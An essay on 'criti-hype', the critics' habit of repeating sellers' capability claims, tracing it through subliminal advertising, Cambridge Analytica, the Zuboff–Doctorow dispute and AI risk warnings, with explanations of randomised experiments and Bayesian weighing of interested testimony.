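# When critics of technology repeat developers' capability claims: ad targeting, social media and AI

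## What it means for a critic to inherit a capability claim

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads the inflated claims of the people who sell it. Suppose a company tells advertisers that its ads can change minds at will, and a critic then warns the public that they can. Although the critic is alarmed by what the company boasts about, both make the same claim about what the ads can do, and the critic may have no evidence for it beyond the company's word.

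A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a certain thing to a certain degree. Critics inherit such a claim when they accept it from the seller without checking it and object only to the consequences. The claim may be true, but neither the critic nor anyone who relies on the critic knows whether it is.

### The origin of the term

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021. Vice gives the title of his essay as "You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers advertise, defines criti-hype as criticism that "both needs and feeds" the hype around its target. Such criticism needs the hype because a weak technology would give critics little to warn about, and feeds it because each warning repeats the sales claim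 to a new audience.

One of Vinsel's examples was Shoshana Zuboff, who is known for her work on "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. According to Umbau's 2023 essay *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, Vinsel chose her because she often repeats bold marketing language uncritically. The writer Cory Doctorow made the same criticism of Barack Obama in April 2022, after Obama blamed "the algorithm" for the rise of conspiratorial thinking in a speech at Stanford University. In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, Doctorow compared the speech to Google and Facebook's pitch to advertisers, which he paraphrased as a claim that their competitors ask consumers to buy your product, while "we order them to". He imagined Google adding Obama's condemnation to its sales literature. This is conjecture, since Doctorow gives no example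 of a warning that raised a platform's ad sales.

Sharma gives the example of emotion recognition, software that purports to read people's feelings, usually from their faces. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that it would let governments spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A law based on that worry might ban police from using the software at protests but let employers keep screening job applicants with it, and its makers could cite the law as evidence that the product works. Senator Ron Wyden supported a European ban on the same technology in 2023 for the opposite reason, that it was "bunk science". The two senators could vote for the same bill, but their different reasons would lead them to draft different ones. Sharma sides with Wyden, citing research that people do not express emotions in a uniform way, though he concedes that many researchers and companies think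 this problem can be overcome.

Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. By that definition, anyone who accuses a critic of criti-hype is making a technical claim that the capability is absent or smaller than advertised. They need evidence for that claim, just as the seller needs evidence for the original one.

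### Four questions inside one warning

The warning "Their ads change minds at will" combines four separate questions: whether the system can do this, whether anyone uses it this way, whether harm follows, and whether the practice is wrong even if it fails.

Tests can measure what a technology is capable of, but public debate often does without them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that shared assumptions promoted by industry took the place of evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of "curing cancer". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said AI would "help stop climate change", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned for years about the dangers of AI, put its cash value at $14 quadrillion or more. These are forecasts that nobody in the room could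 check. The same is true of the prediction, which the paper takes from the linguist Emily Bender, that the technology will never live up to its hype.

Whether and how people use a system has to be observed. A system may pass every test and go unused, or people may buy it mainly for a more mundane purpose. Vinsel returned to this in 2024. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his argument that researchers who publicly decry the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which therefore cannot be causing those harms.

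A capability can be real and used without causing harm. For example, an ad that moves a few voters may be offset by another ad that moves them back. A product that lacks the capability can also cause harm, as when software misreads an applicant's face and she loses the job as a result. Critics who assume that a product must work to be dangerous will overlook this second kind of case.

Ad targeting can be wrong whether or not it works, as a European case about data collection shows. In September 2023 the European Commission ran ads on X, formerly Twitter, to promote its proposed law on child sexual abuse material. A Dutch citizen complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Commission had included and excluded users based on whether they had interacted with posts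 containing chosen keywords, some of which referred to political parties, politicians, Eurosceptic or nationalist opinions and religious beliefs. On 13 December 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had processed data on the complainant's political opinions and religious beliefs without a valid legal basis. It issued only a reprimand because the campaign was over.

That finding does not depend on whether any Dutch voter changed their mind. But noyb, the privacy organisation that represented the complainant, also made a claim about persuasion. It said the Commission had tried to "flip" opinion in the Netherlands, and its lawyer Felix Mikolasch added, "Since Cambridge Analytica it is clear that targeted ads can influence democracy." (Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.) Doctorow also judges conduct separately from its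 effectiveness. He discusses an experiment in which Facebook tried to raise voter turnout among users who had not agreed to take part, and concludes that the company acted unethically and also that it was not very good at controlling minds.

Some objections do depend on the capability. The complaint that targeted ads are deciding elections is stronger the more votes the ads move, so a critic who makes it has to care how many votes that is.

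### Rejecting a claim because the seller profits

The opposite error is to conclude that a system cannot do something because the people who say it can are making money from it. Logic textbooks call this a circumstantial ad hominem, an attack on the speaker's situation in place of the argument. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* explains that the fallacy is persuasive because it resembles the legitimate concern about conflicts of interest in judges and journalists. A seller's financial interest is a good reason to ask for better evidence, and how far it should lower the probability of the claim can be calculated, but it does not make the claim false.

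Writing about AI contains many examples, some of them mild. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that claims of human-like reasoning deserve scepticism because the people who profit most from them also claim to know the research best. This call for scepticism is sound, but the paper also says it is "plausible and necessary to assume" an economic or political reason for continuing to oversell test results. That assumes the results are oversold, which only examining the tests could establish. The Umbau essay, which used Vinsel's term to attack a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, dismissed ChatGPT as "a text generator" with no idea what it was doing. That describes the output fairly but doesn't establish what the text might be good for. The text could be a working computer program or a persuasive argument.

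The same reasoning appears in arguments about danger. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) says that the industry's elites cultivate and weaponise alarm about AI. One reply, a LessWrong forum post called *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing his worries about advanced AI before DeepMind, the first of today's leading laboratories, existed. This is good evidence that the laboratories did not invent the fear, but it does not show that the fear is justified, since people can sincerely hold a mistaken idea for a long time. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more directly that arguments about executives' schemes cannot show where the research is heading.

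Motives are also easy to argue either way. In 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it would not release it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin inferred that the company was giving up a fortune for safety. *Against credulous AI hype* objected that Wiblin had not considered that Anthropic might be building excitement for a model that was not ready. Both explanations fit the announcement. Results from outsiders with access to the model would show which is right, but further thought about Anthropic's motives would not.

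### Targeting, persuasion and manipulation

Claims about advertising are hard to check partly because "works" can mean several things. Targeting means using what is known about people to choose who sees which message. A shop that advertises cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders is targeting. Doctorow uses this example to show what ad platforms do well, which is finding people, and he distinguishes that from convincing them. Microtargeting combines several personal attributes, such as age, party and personality, to choose or write a message for small groups or individuals.

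A message persuades people when it changes what they think or do. Finding a buyer who already wanted the product involves little persuasion. A campaign can also persuade people without any benefit from targeting, if one good message moves everybody about equally. The useful measure for judging microtargeting is therefore the targeting gain, which is the extra persuasion from matching messages to people instead of showing everyone the single best message.

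Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about it. Most accounts describe influence that gets around a person's judgement, by hiding its purpose or by exploiting a weakness such as fear or compulsion. In the pitch that Doctorow attributes to the platforms, they promise to "bypass a user's critical faculties", which is a claim of manipulation. Experiments on persuasion usually measure how far opinions move, not whether the influence got around people's judgement. An accurate statistic and a frightening lie might move opinions equally far, so the size of the effect doesn't show whether a message is manipulative.

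### How researchers measure an effect

Comparing people who saw a targeted ad with people who did not is a nearly worthless test of whether the ad works. Cheerleaders who see an ad for cheerleading uniforms will buy more uniforms than other people, but they would have done so anyway. A seller who reports the difference as the ad's effect is taking credit for the platform's skill at finding cheerleaders.

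Random assignment removes the problem. Researchers randomly choose who gets the message (the treatment group) and who gets nothing, or something irrelevant (the control group). If the groups are large, they will have about the same shares of cheerleaders, pensioners and party members, so a later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the message.

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people watch an ad for a policy and a control group of 1,000 watch an ad for soap. Afterwards, 420 people in the first group (42%) support the policy, compared with 400 (40%) in the control group. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, or 20 more supporters per thousand viewers. A seller might prefer to call it a 5% increase, which is also correct because 2 is 5% of 40.

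Chance alone could produce a gap of that size, because no two random groups are identical. The standard error expresses how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers ran the study again and again. For two percentages it is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives a range from −2.3 to +6.3 points. Intervals built in this way contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 studies. This one is compatible with an ad that does nothing, with one that backfires a little, and with one that wins over six people in a hundred. The experimenters cannot say that the ad works. They can say that it does not change minds at will, because an effect of 30 or 50 points lies far outside the range. With 10,000 people in each group and the same percentages,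 the interval would shrink to between 0.6 and 3.4 points, and the ad would have a small but real effect.

Targeting gains are even harder to detect. If each member of a third group sees a version of the ad chosen for them, and 43% of that group support the policy, the targeting gain is 1 point. To have an 80% chance of telling a true 2-point effect from zero, a study needs about 9,500 people per group, and for a 1-point gain it needs about 38,000. A study that finds no targeting gain may therefore have been too small to detect one.

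Many studies measure opinions on a scale instead of with a yes-or-no question, and the scales differ. To compare results, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an ad that raises the average by 1 point has an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The 2-point shift in the yes-or-no example is also about 0.04 standard deviations.

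Where the experiment takes place also matters. In a survey experiment, recruited participants receive randomly assigned messages and then give their views, usually within minutes. They have agreed to pay attention, and no rival campaign interrupts them. A field experiment randomly varies what people see in ordinary life and measures what they do afterwards, which may be a purchase or a vote weeks later. Many people in the treatment group will scroll past the ad or never open the app. If an ad moves those who watch it by 2 points, but only a quarter of the group watches, the average effect across the whole group is half a point. Researchers still compare the whole groups because people who watch differ from those who don't, so counting only the watchers would bring back the cheerleader problem.

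Fading memories and opposing messages can reduce the field result further. Repetition can increase it, since a campaign may reach the same person twenty times and a survey usually shows them the ad once. A survey experiment estimates the effect a message can have on people who pay attention to it, while a field experiment estimates the effect a campaign has on the people it targets, so the two can produce different results for the same ad without either being wrong.

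## Company statements about ad targeting and what investigators found

Experiments have played little part in the public argument about ad targeting. People on all sides have relied instead on what companies say about their products, what former employees say about the companies, and what investigators find in company files. These sources are good evidence of what a company did and told its customers, but much weaker evidence of whether the advertising worked. Critics have been confusing these two questions since at least 1957.

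### James Vicary's popcorn

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, called a press conference to launch the Subliminal Projection Company. "Subliminal" means below the threshold of awareness. According to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, Vicary said he had spent six weeks flashing "drink Coke" and "eat popcorn" over the film in a New Jersey cinema, for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. He said popcorn sales rose 57.5% and Coke sales 18.1%.

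Americans were ready to believe him. Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* had warned that same year that advertisers were using psychology to steer people's habits without their noticing. Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares* describes what followed. In October, Representative William Dawson asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, to investigate. Dawson said that a working version in political hands would be "made to order for the establishment and maintenance of a totalitarian government". The novelist Aldous Huxley voiced his fears on television. In November, the broadcasters' trade association asked its 300 member stations to hold off on using the technique, and Britain and Australia later banned it.

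Vicary claimed less for his messages than his critics did. He said they increased popcorn sales, while the critics worried about dictatorship. He also said the messages could only remind people of things they already wanted, and in January 1958, at a demonstration for members of Congress, he called them "a very weak persuader". By then he had a business to protect from regulators, so playing down the messages' power served his interests, as exaggerating it had earlier.

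The popcorn claim did not last either. Vicary refused to release his data. Three University of Michigan psychologists dismissed the test as vague and uncontrolled, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958). Without a comparison group, a hot summer or the film, *Picnic*, could explain a rise in Coke sales. Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, reports that an independent research company later ran a controlled test of the machine and found no increase in sales of either product. During one programme, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed a message 352 times telling viewers to telephone, and calls did not go up. About 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message. None guessed correctly, but almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn.

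In a 1962 interview, Vicary said his company had done only the research it needed to file a patent and that its data were "too small to be meaningful". Vokey takes this as a confession that Vicary invented the whole study. Vicary admitted slightly less than that in the words quoted, but by his own account he had no meaningful data to support the sales figures.

Vicary had no good evidence that subliminal advertising raised sales, but many people continued to believe it did. By the 1980s, more than 80% of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising, and roughly 70% of those thought it raised sales. They may have been partly right, since Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* describes newer research in which subliminal ads influenced people under certain circumstances.

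### How Cambridge Analytica obtained the Facebook data

Vicary's data barely existed. Cambridge Analytica's were real, and the firm got them by deception.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the pages people "like" on Facebook could predict their scores on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They said that with enough likes their algorithm might judge someone's personality better than a spouse could. Cambridge Analytica, founded in December 2013 as part of a British group called SCL, wanted to sell this kind of profiling to American political campaigns. Phillips described what the firm did next in *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which ruled against Cambridge Analytica in 2019.

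The firm approached Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who already had a Facebook app. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to data about users' friends, but existing apps like Kogan's could keep it for another year. In June Kogan's new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract to collect the Facebook profiles of people in 11 US states, score their personalities and match them to voter records. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid the costs of more than $500,000.

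A survey company then recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars. The survey asked for access to their Facebook data, and at first half of them refused, so Kogan and the firm added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads to their profile. It also collected the names, birthdates, locations and likes of their friends, who had never seen the survey.

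A model trained on the participants' answers and likes could score anyone's personality from likes alone, so Kogan could score the participants' friends too. The 250,000 to 270,000 participants gave the firm data on 50 to 65 million other people, including at least 30 million identifiable US consumers.

The FTC's account alone would call for caution, because the FTC accepted these facts as alleged when Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked from seized computers and witness interviews and described the same route in its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). It also found that people connected with the project had kept data in personal Gmail accounts. Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, gave Facebook a signed certificate in 2017 stating that the data were gone, though his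 staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

None of the penalties required proof that an ad had changed a vote. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and agreed to pay $5 billion in the United States, where the FTC had accused it of deceiving users about their control over their information. SCL Elections had to pay £18,000 after a British prosecution for ignoring a legal order, and Nix was banned from acting as a company director for seven years.

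### What the firm sold, and who repeated it

In September 2016 Nix gave a talk at the Concordia Summit, a conference in New York. Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election?* (2017) quotes him as saying that "it's personality that drives behavior" and that behaviour influences how people vote. He said the firm had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States and held 4,000 to 5,000 pieces of data on each.

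Nix showed how this would work with gun rights. Neurotic, conscientious voters would see a burglar's hand smashing a window, with a gun presented as insurance. Agreeable voters who were closed to new experience would see a man and a child shooting ducks at sunset. Both ads sound plausible, which helps to explain why the pitch was so effective on conference audiences. Nix offered Ted Cruz's presidential campaign as proof, saying that fewer than 40% of Americans had heard of the senator before the firm began working for him. When Donald Trump won in November, Nix credited the firm's "revolutionary approach to data-driven communication". Mother Jones reports that he then toured Australia, India, Brazil and other countries looking for political clients.

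A month after the election, the Swiss publication *Das Magazin* told this story as a warning. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger, 2016) gives the English text, subtitled "The Data that Turned the World Upside Down". The article describes the Concordia talk at length and repeats Nix's statement that Trump's team tested 175,000 variations of its ads on the day of the third presidential debate. It includes some doubts, such as a Cruz campaign client's description of the firm's embedded staff as "like an extra wheel". But most of what it says about the firm's power comes from Nix, and Grassegger adds alarm. Readers shared the story more than 350,000 times.

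The whistleblower Christopher Wylie gave the warning new authority in 2018, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Cambridge Analytica had worked to exploit "some of the worst vulnerabilities in people, such as neuroticism, paranoia and racial biases" (NPR Illinois, 2018). Wylie worked at the firm in 2013 and 2014, so he was in a position to know what it was trying to build, but he did not witness the 2016 campaign. His account of the firm's aims is not evidence of how often it succeeded. Senator Dianne Feinstein was careful to speak of "efforts" to use the data to influence elections in her *Prepared Statement by Senator Dianne Feinstein of California* (2018), written for the same hearing.

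The committee also heard the opposite view from Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University. He testified that it was "implausible" that the firm had predicted personalities from Facebook likes and then used the predictions to target ads effectively (Mcneil, 2018, *Did Cambridge Analytica sway the election?*).

Doubts had been in print for more than a year. BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out* drew on interviews with 13 former employees, campaign staff and Republican consultants, who suggested that the Trump campaign had never used psychographics, or profiling by personality. Gary Coby, who ran Trump's digital advertising, called the figure of 175,000 personality-based ads a "100% Lie". The firm said it had not gone deeply into psychographics for Trump "because we simply did not have the time", but its website still carried articles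 praising their role in his campaign.

These witnesses had interests too. The 13 insisted on anonymity, some worked for rival consultancies, and Coby would naturally want the credit for Trump's digital campaign to go to the people who ran it. The company's admission is stronger evidence because it contradicts the company's own sales pitch.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and prominent critic of the technology industry who has written about the damage that algorithms do, did not repeat the claim. *Das Magazin* had cited her remark that Trump behaved like an algorithm following its audience. Two months later, in *The Trump 'secret sauce' turned out to be just ketchup*, O'Neil (2017) told readers not to believe the hype about Cambridge Analytica and said its supposed edge had "been around for ages".

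### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO had the best access to evidence of any investigator. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct how the firm had processed personal information.

SCL's marketing material promised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought that this might be an exaggeration, and the inventory it recovered, though incomplete, makes it possible to see by how much. These were the main sets of data about individuals in September 2015:

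| Data | Items per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five, and each would have had about 4,100 items. People who appeared only in the first two had about 550 each. Big files were not unusual, since campaigns of both parties routinely buy data on voters' ages, magazine subscriptions and television habits.

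The firm's methods were also ordinary. Its data scientists downloaded free, widely used software libraries and tested different models to see which predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. The models had some success with people whose data had helped train them, but the ICO judged that their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between their work and the firm's public claims.

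Even if the predictions were accurate, Nix's pitch also depended on the claim that an ad matched to someone's personality would persuade them better than a good ad for everybody. Stafford notes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that in tests, any such gain is small compared with how much ads differ in persuasiveness.

It is unclear how much the Facebook data were used. The firm added them to its voter database and produced scores for partisanship and other traits, which could be used to find groups of similar people to advertise to. The ICO suspected that some of this work informed advertising in the 2016 presidential race, but it could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used the GSR data. It also found signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee. This casts some doubt on the claim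 by BuzzFeed's sources that psychographics went unused, though the campaign may never have acted on the models.

The answer was clearer on Brexit, because the GSR data that Cambridge Analytica received covered American voters and nobody could have used them in the British referendum. The ICO found only early enquiries and a limited analysis of membership data from the UK Independence Party. Byline Times (2020) complained that Brexit supporters then presented the ICO's narrow letter as proof that there had been no wrongdoing. That complaint was right, since Vote Leave and Leave.EU had paid penalties of £40,000 and £15,000 for breaking the law. Its claim that informed inquirers had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns was less convincing, because *Das Magazin* had called the company "integral" to the Brexit campaign.

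Within days of the scandal breaking, Morris (2018) rightly argued in *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* that the abuse of Facebook users' trust was real but that the firm was hardly the master manipulator it claimed to be. Much of the later argument has confused these two points, either by treating the theft of data as proof of power over voters or by treating the firm's weakness as a reason not to mind the theft.

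### Zuboff and *The Social Dilemma*

Cambridge Analytica was a small contractor, but Shoshana Zuboff made a similar case against the platforms themselves in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that Google, and later Facebook, found that people leave behind far more data than the companies need to run their services. The companies used the surplus to predict what people would do next and sold the predictions to advertisers. In her account, competition then pushed them from watching people towards shaping what they do, because steering behaviour is the most reliable way to predict it.

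Her evidence that companies watch people is extensive, and much of it comes from the companies' own patents, policies and public statements. Her evidence that they steer people's behavior comes partly from executives' descriptions of what their products can do, and partly from cases such as Pokémon Go, a phone game that drew players to businesses that paid for the visits. The game did move people around, but a good coupon can do that too, and the players knew they were playing a game. She also cites experiments that Facebook ran on its users, including one on whether emotions spread through the news feed. Such experiments are much better evidence of influence than an executive's description, but how strong an influence they show depends on the size of the effects.

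*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film directed by Jeff Orlowski, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Its central figure is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Loeb's *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* gives a detailed and hostile account of the film. Harris and other former insiders explain that platforms try to keep users coming back, recruit new ones and show them better-placed ads, and that engineers constantly test small changes to see which hold people's attention longest. Harris concludes that the industry has built tools that "destabilize and erode the fabric of society".

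The insiders are good witnesses to what their employers asked for and what the engineers measured. But a test of whether a red button keeps people scrolling for longer doesn't show whether the scrolling changes their politics. The film covers that step with a scripted story, which can't show that this happens in real life. In the story, a teenager called Ben falls for a conspiratorial movement and joins it while an actor playing the algorithm schemes to keep him on his phone.

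Loeb mainly objects that the people who built the platforms are using the film to rehabilitate themselves, and he thinks viewers should not trust them to lead the repairs. He also corrects Harris's claim that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, since many people did. But he accepts that the platforms are "pushing and prodding you down particular paths", so he too largely accepts the insiders' description of what the platforms can do.

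### Doctorow's objection

In 2020, Cory Doctorow published *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, a short book replying to Zuboff. In a summary for Boing Boing, he described her thesis as the claim that technology companies use machine learning "to effectively control our minds", and that break-ups and ordinary privacy law therefore cannot restrain them. This is an opponent's paraphrase, and it is blunter than her book. Doctorow shares her alarm about the companies' influence but thinks she is wrong about the source of that influence.

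His first point is that critics are repeating a pitch to advertisers with no better evidence for it, the same charge of criti-hype he later brought against Obama. In a talk to a Norwegian audience, published by EFF (2020), he called such criticism "a kind of backhanded compliment", because calling someone an evil genius still credits them with genius. He adds that the big platforms have misled advertisers about how many ads they show and to whom, so it would be odd to trust them only when they say that the ads work. CJR's *How can we fight surveillance capitalism?* (2020) quotes him as saying that everyone who has claimed to have a system of lasting persuasion was "either kidding themselves or the rest of us".

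The bad record of earlier sellers is a good reason to start out doubtful, but it cannot settle what a new system does. Doctorow's essay for Pluralistic therefore reports, among other numbers, that Procter & Gamble cut $100 million a year from its online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Like Vicary's popcorn test, this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so it proves little. Sales might have risen if the company had kept the ads.

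His other example is better because it comes from an experiment. When Facebook tried to raise turnout among 61 million users in an American election, it produced about 280,000 extra votes, equal to less than half of one percent of those users. Doctorow says that American elections "aren't decided by 0.39% margins", but Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 percentage points, and George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Doctorow concedes that the same number of votes in a single state could have changed several recent results. His figures are strong evidence against mind control, but a campaign in a close race would still want an effect of that size.

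Doctorow's own explanation is monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they rarely look anywhere else. Companies that lock customers in can decide which apps those customers may use. An industry of four or five firms can agree on what it wants from politicians and afford to get it. He also blames monopoly for the spread of conspiracy theories. When regulators side with the companies they oversee, as he says they did with the makers of opioid painkillers, people have good reason to distrust official accounts, and some believe cranks instead.

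Much of Doctorow's account is plausible, and the control app stores have over phones is easy to document. But he doesn't hold the account to the standard he applies to Zuboff. He gives no measurement of how much concentrated markets increase belief in conspiracies. His search example is also a claim about influence over what people think, though by more ordinary means than psychological profiling. He calls his account simpler, which is a reason to test it first.

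The dispute affects which policies make sense. If the main danger is technology that is very good at persuading people, breaking up the company that owns it might only leave several smaller companies with the same technology, and governments would do better to restrict its use. Strict rules on content could make a monopoly problem worse, because only the largest companies can afford to comply with them. Doctorow would block mergers, break companies up and make them open their services to competitors.

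In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) agreed with Doctorow about the damage that monopolies do, and with Zuboff that surveillance capitalism has features that make it "particularly unethical and incompatible with a free society".

Schneier is right that much of Zuboff's case holds despite Doctorow's objection. A company that records where people go, what they read and whom they talk to has power over them even if its ads don't work. It can hand the record to a government or lose it to thieves, and people who know someone is watching may stop saying what they think. Doctorow agrees with much of this, and warns that companies' files on people could be used to "compromise and neutralize opposition to the status quo". Zuboff's argument about autonomy is more mixed. People can object to being experimented on without their consent, whatever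 the result. But the claim that companies are taking away people's ability to decide for themselves needs evidence of that effect.

### Evidence of intent, conduct and sales

Documents and testimony are often the only way to find out what a company meant to do. For example, a senior Trump campaign official told Bloomberg before the election that one aim was to "suppress" the votes of groups likely to support Hillary Clinton, a remark that *Das Magazin* later repeated. The campaign showed some Black voters a clip of Clinton that it hoped would discourage them from voting for her. The official's remark is strong evidence of intent, and many people would find the plan objectionable even if those voters turned out as usual.

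Investigators can also establish what a company did, as the FTC did when it compared the promise made to the app's users with the data the app collected. They can also compare what a company advertised with what it had, as the ICO did with the claim of 5,000 data points.

More files would not have shown the ICO whether the ads changed votes. Even with a complete log of which voter saw which ad, it would not have known how those people would have voted without the ads. Success stories don't settle the question either. Cambridge Analytica worked for three candidates for the same Republican nomination, Ben Carson, Ted Cruz and then Trump, and after the election it advertised its work for the one who won. According to Kroll (2018), Carson's staff came away thinking that the firm was "at best in over its head and at worst a sham". Cruz became much better known while the firm was working for him,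 but so do most senators who run for president.

For the same reason, none of these investigations proved that the ads had no effect. The ICO's findings make a large effect from psychological profiling unlikely, since the predictions were probably poor and the firm's own staff doubted them, but the findings don't rule out a small effect. A campaign could have measured the effect with a field experiment on its target voters. A former campaign staffer told BuzzFeed News that whenever campaign staff wanted to test psychographics, Cambridge Analytica's people "would get very hesitant".

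## How much a claim from an interested party should change a belief

A seller's claim is usually weak evidence because the seller would probably make it whether or not it was true. Cambridge Analytica had a reason to advertise its personality profiling even if the profiling influenced nobody. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to calculate how weak such evidence is.

The rule starts from a prior, which is the probability someone gives a claim before hearing the new evidence. If H is the hypothesis that a system works and E is the evidence, then

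P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. In words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a sales claim, the likelihood ratio is the chance that the seller would make the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that the seller would make it if it were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was, a higher ratio raises it and a lower one reduces it.

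### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 companies sell ad-targeting systems and 100 of the systems work, so the prior probability that any one system works is 10%. If 95% of the companies with a working system say that it works, and 80% of the others say the same of theirs, a customer will hear the claim from 95 companies with a working system and 720 without one. Since 95 is about 12% of 815, hearing the claim raises the probability that a company's system works from 10% to about 12%.

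| Evidence | Chance if the system works | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller says it works | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| An independent test finds that it works | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| A rival admits that it works | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |

The test in the table has 80% power, meaning it detects 80% of the systems that work, and it wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. So 80 working systems pass, along with 45 others. More than a third of the systems that pass do not work, because only 100 of the 1,000 systems tested work.

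The rival's statement is an admission against interest, because the rival would rather customers believed the opposite. Rivals seldom make such a statement even when it is true, but they are ten times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false.

A seller's silence can also be informative. In this example, only 5 of the 100 companies with a working system say nothing, compared with 180 of the other 900, so the probability that a silent company's system works is below 3%. If fear of a fraud suit cut the share of companies making false claims from 80% to 20% of those without a working system, a claim would raise the probability that the system works to about 35%. This is a reason to give more weight to a company's legal filings than to its conference talks.

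These numbers are invented, and in real cases people have to estimate them and will often disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites real figures from a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. If company-funded reports are almost never unfavourable, a reader learns little from another favourable or neutral one. The gap doesn't prove bias, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

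### Ten critics and one press release

Suppose ten critics read the seller's press release and warn the public that the system is dangerously effective. Someone who treated each warning as new evidence, as strong as the seller's own claim, would multiply the odds by 1.19 eleven times and reach a probability of 42%.

Goldman proved that this is a mistake. The likelihood ratio for a source and a follower together is the source's ratio multiplied by a second fraction:

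Once the source has claimed H, the follower's agreement should multiply the odds that H is true by P(the follower agrees | the source claims H, and H is true) / P(the follower agrees | the source claims H, and H is false).

If the follower is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one, this fraction is 1 and repeating the claim adds no evidence, whether the follower repeats everything the source says or only 40% of it. Ten critics of this kind leave the probability at 12%. If each critic instead repeated 50% of true press releases and 49% of false ones, all ten together would raise it to only 14%.

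A critic's agreement counts only if the critic would have had some chance of noticing if the claim were false. According to Goldman, a critic can have that chance by having separate evidence, such as their own experiment, or by examining the source's reasons and being ready to reject them.

### Whether warnings about AI are marketing

AI companies are a harder case, because some of their most striking claims are warnings about their own products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people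 intend, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

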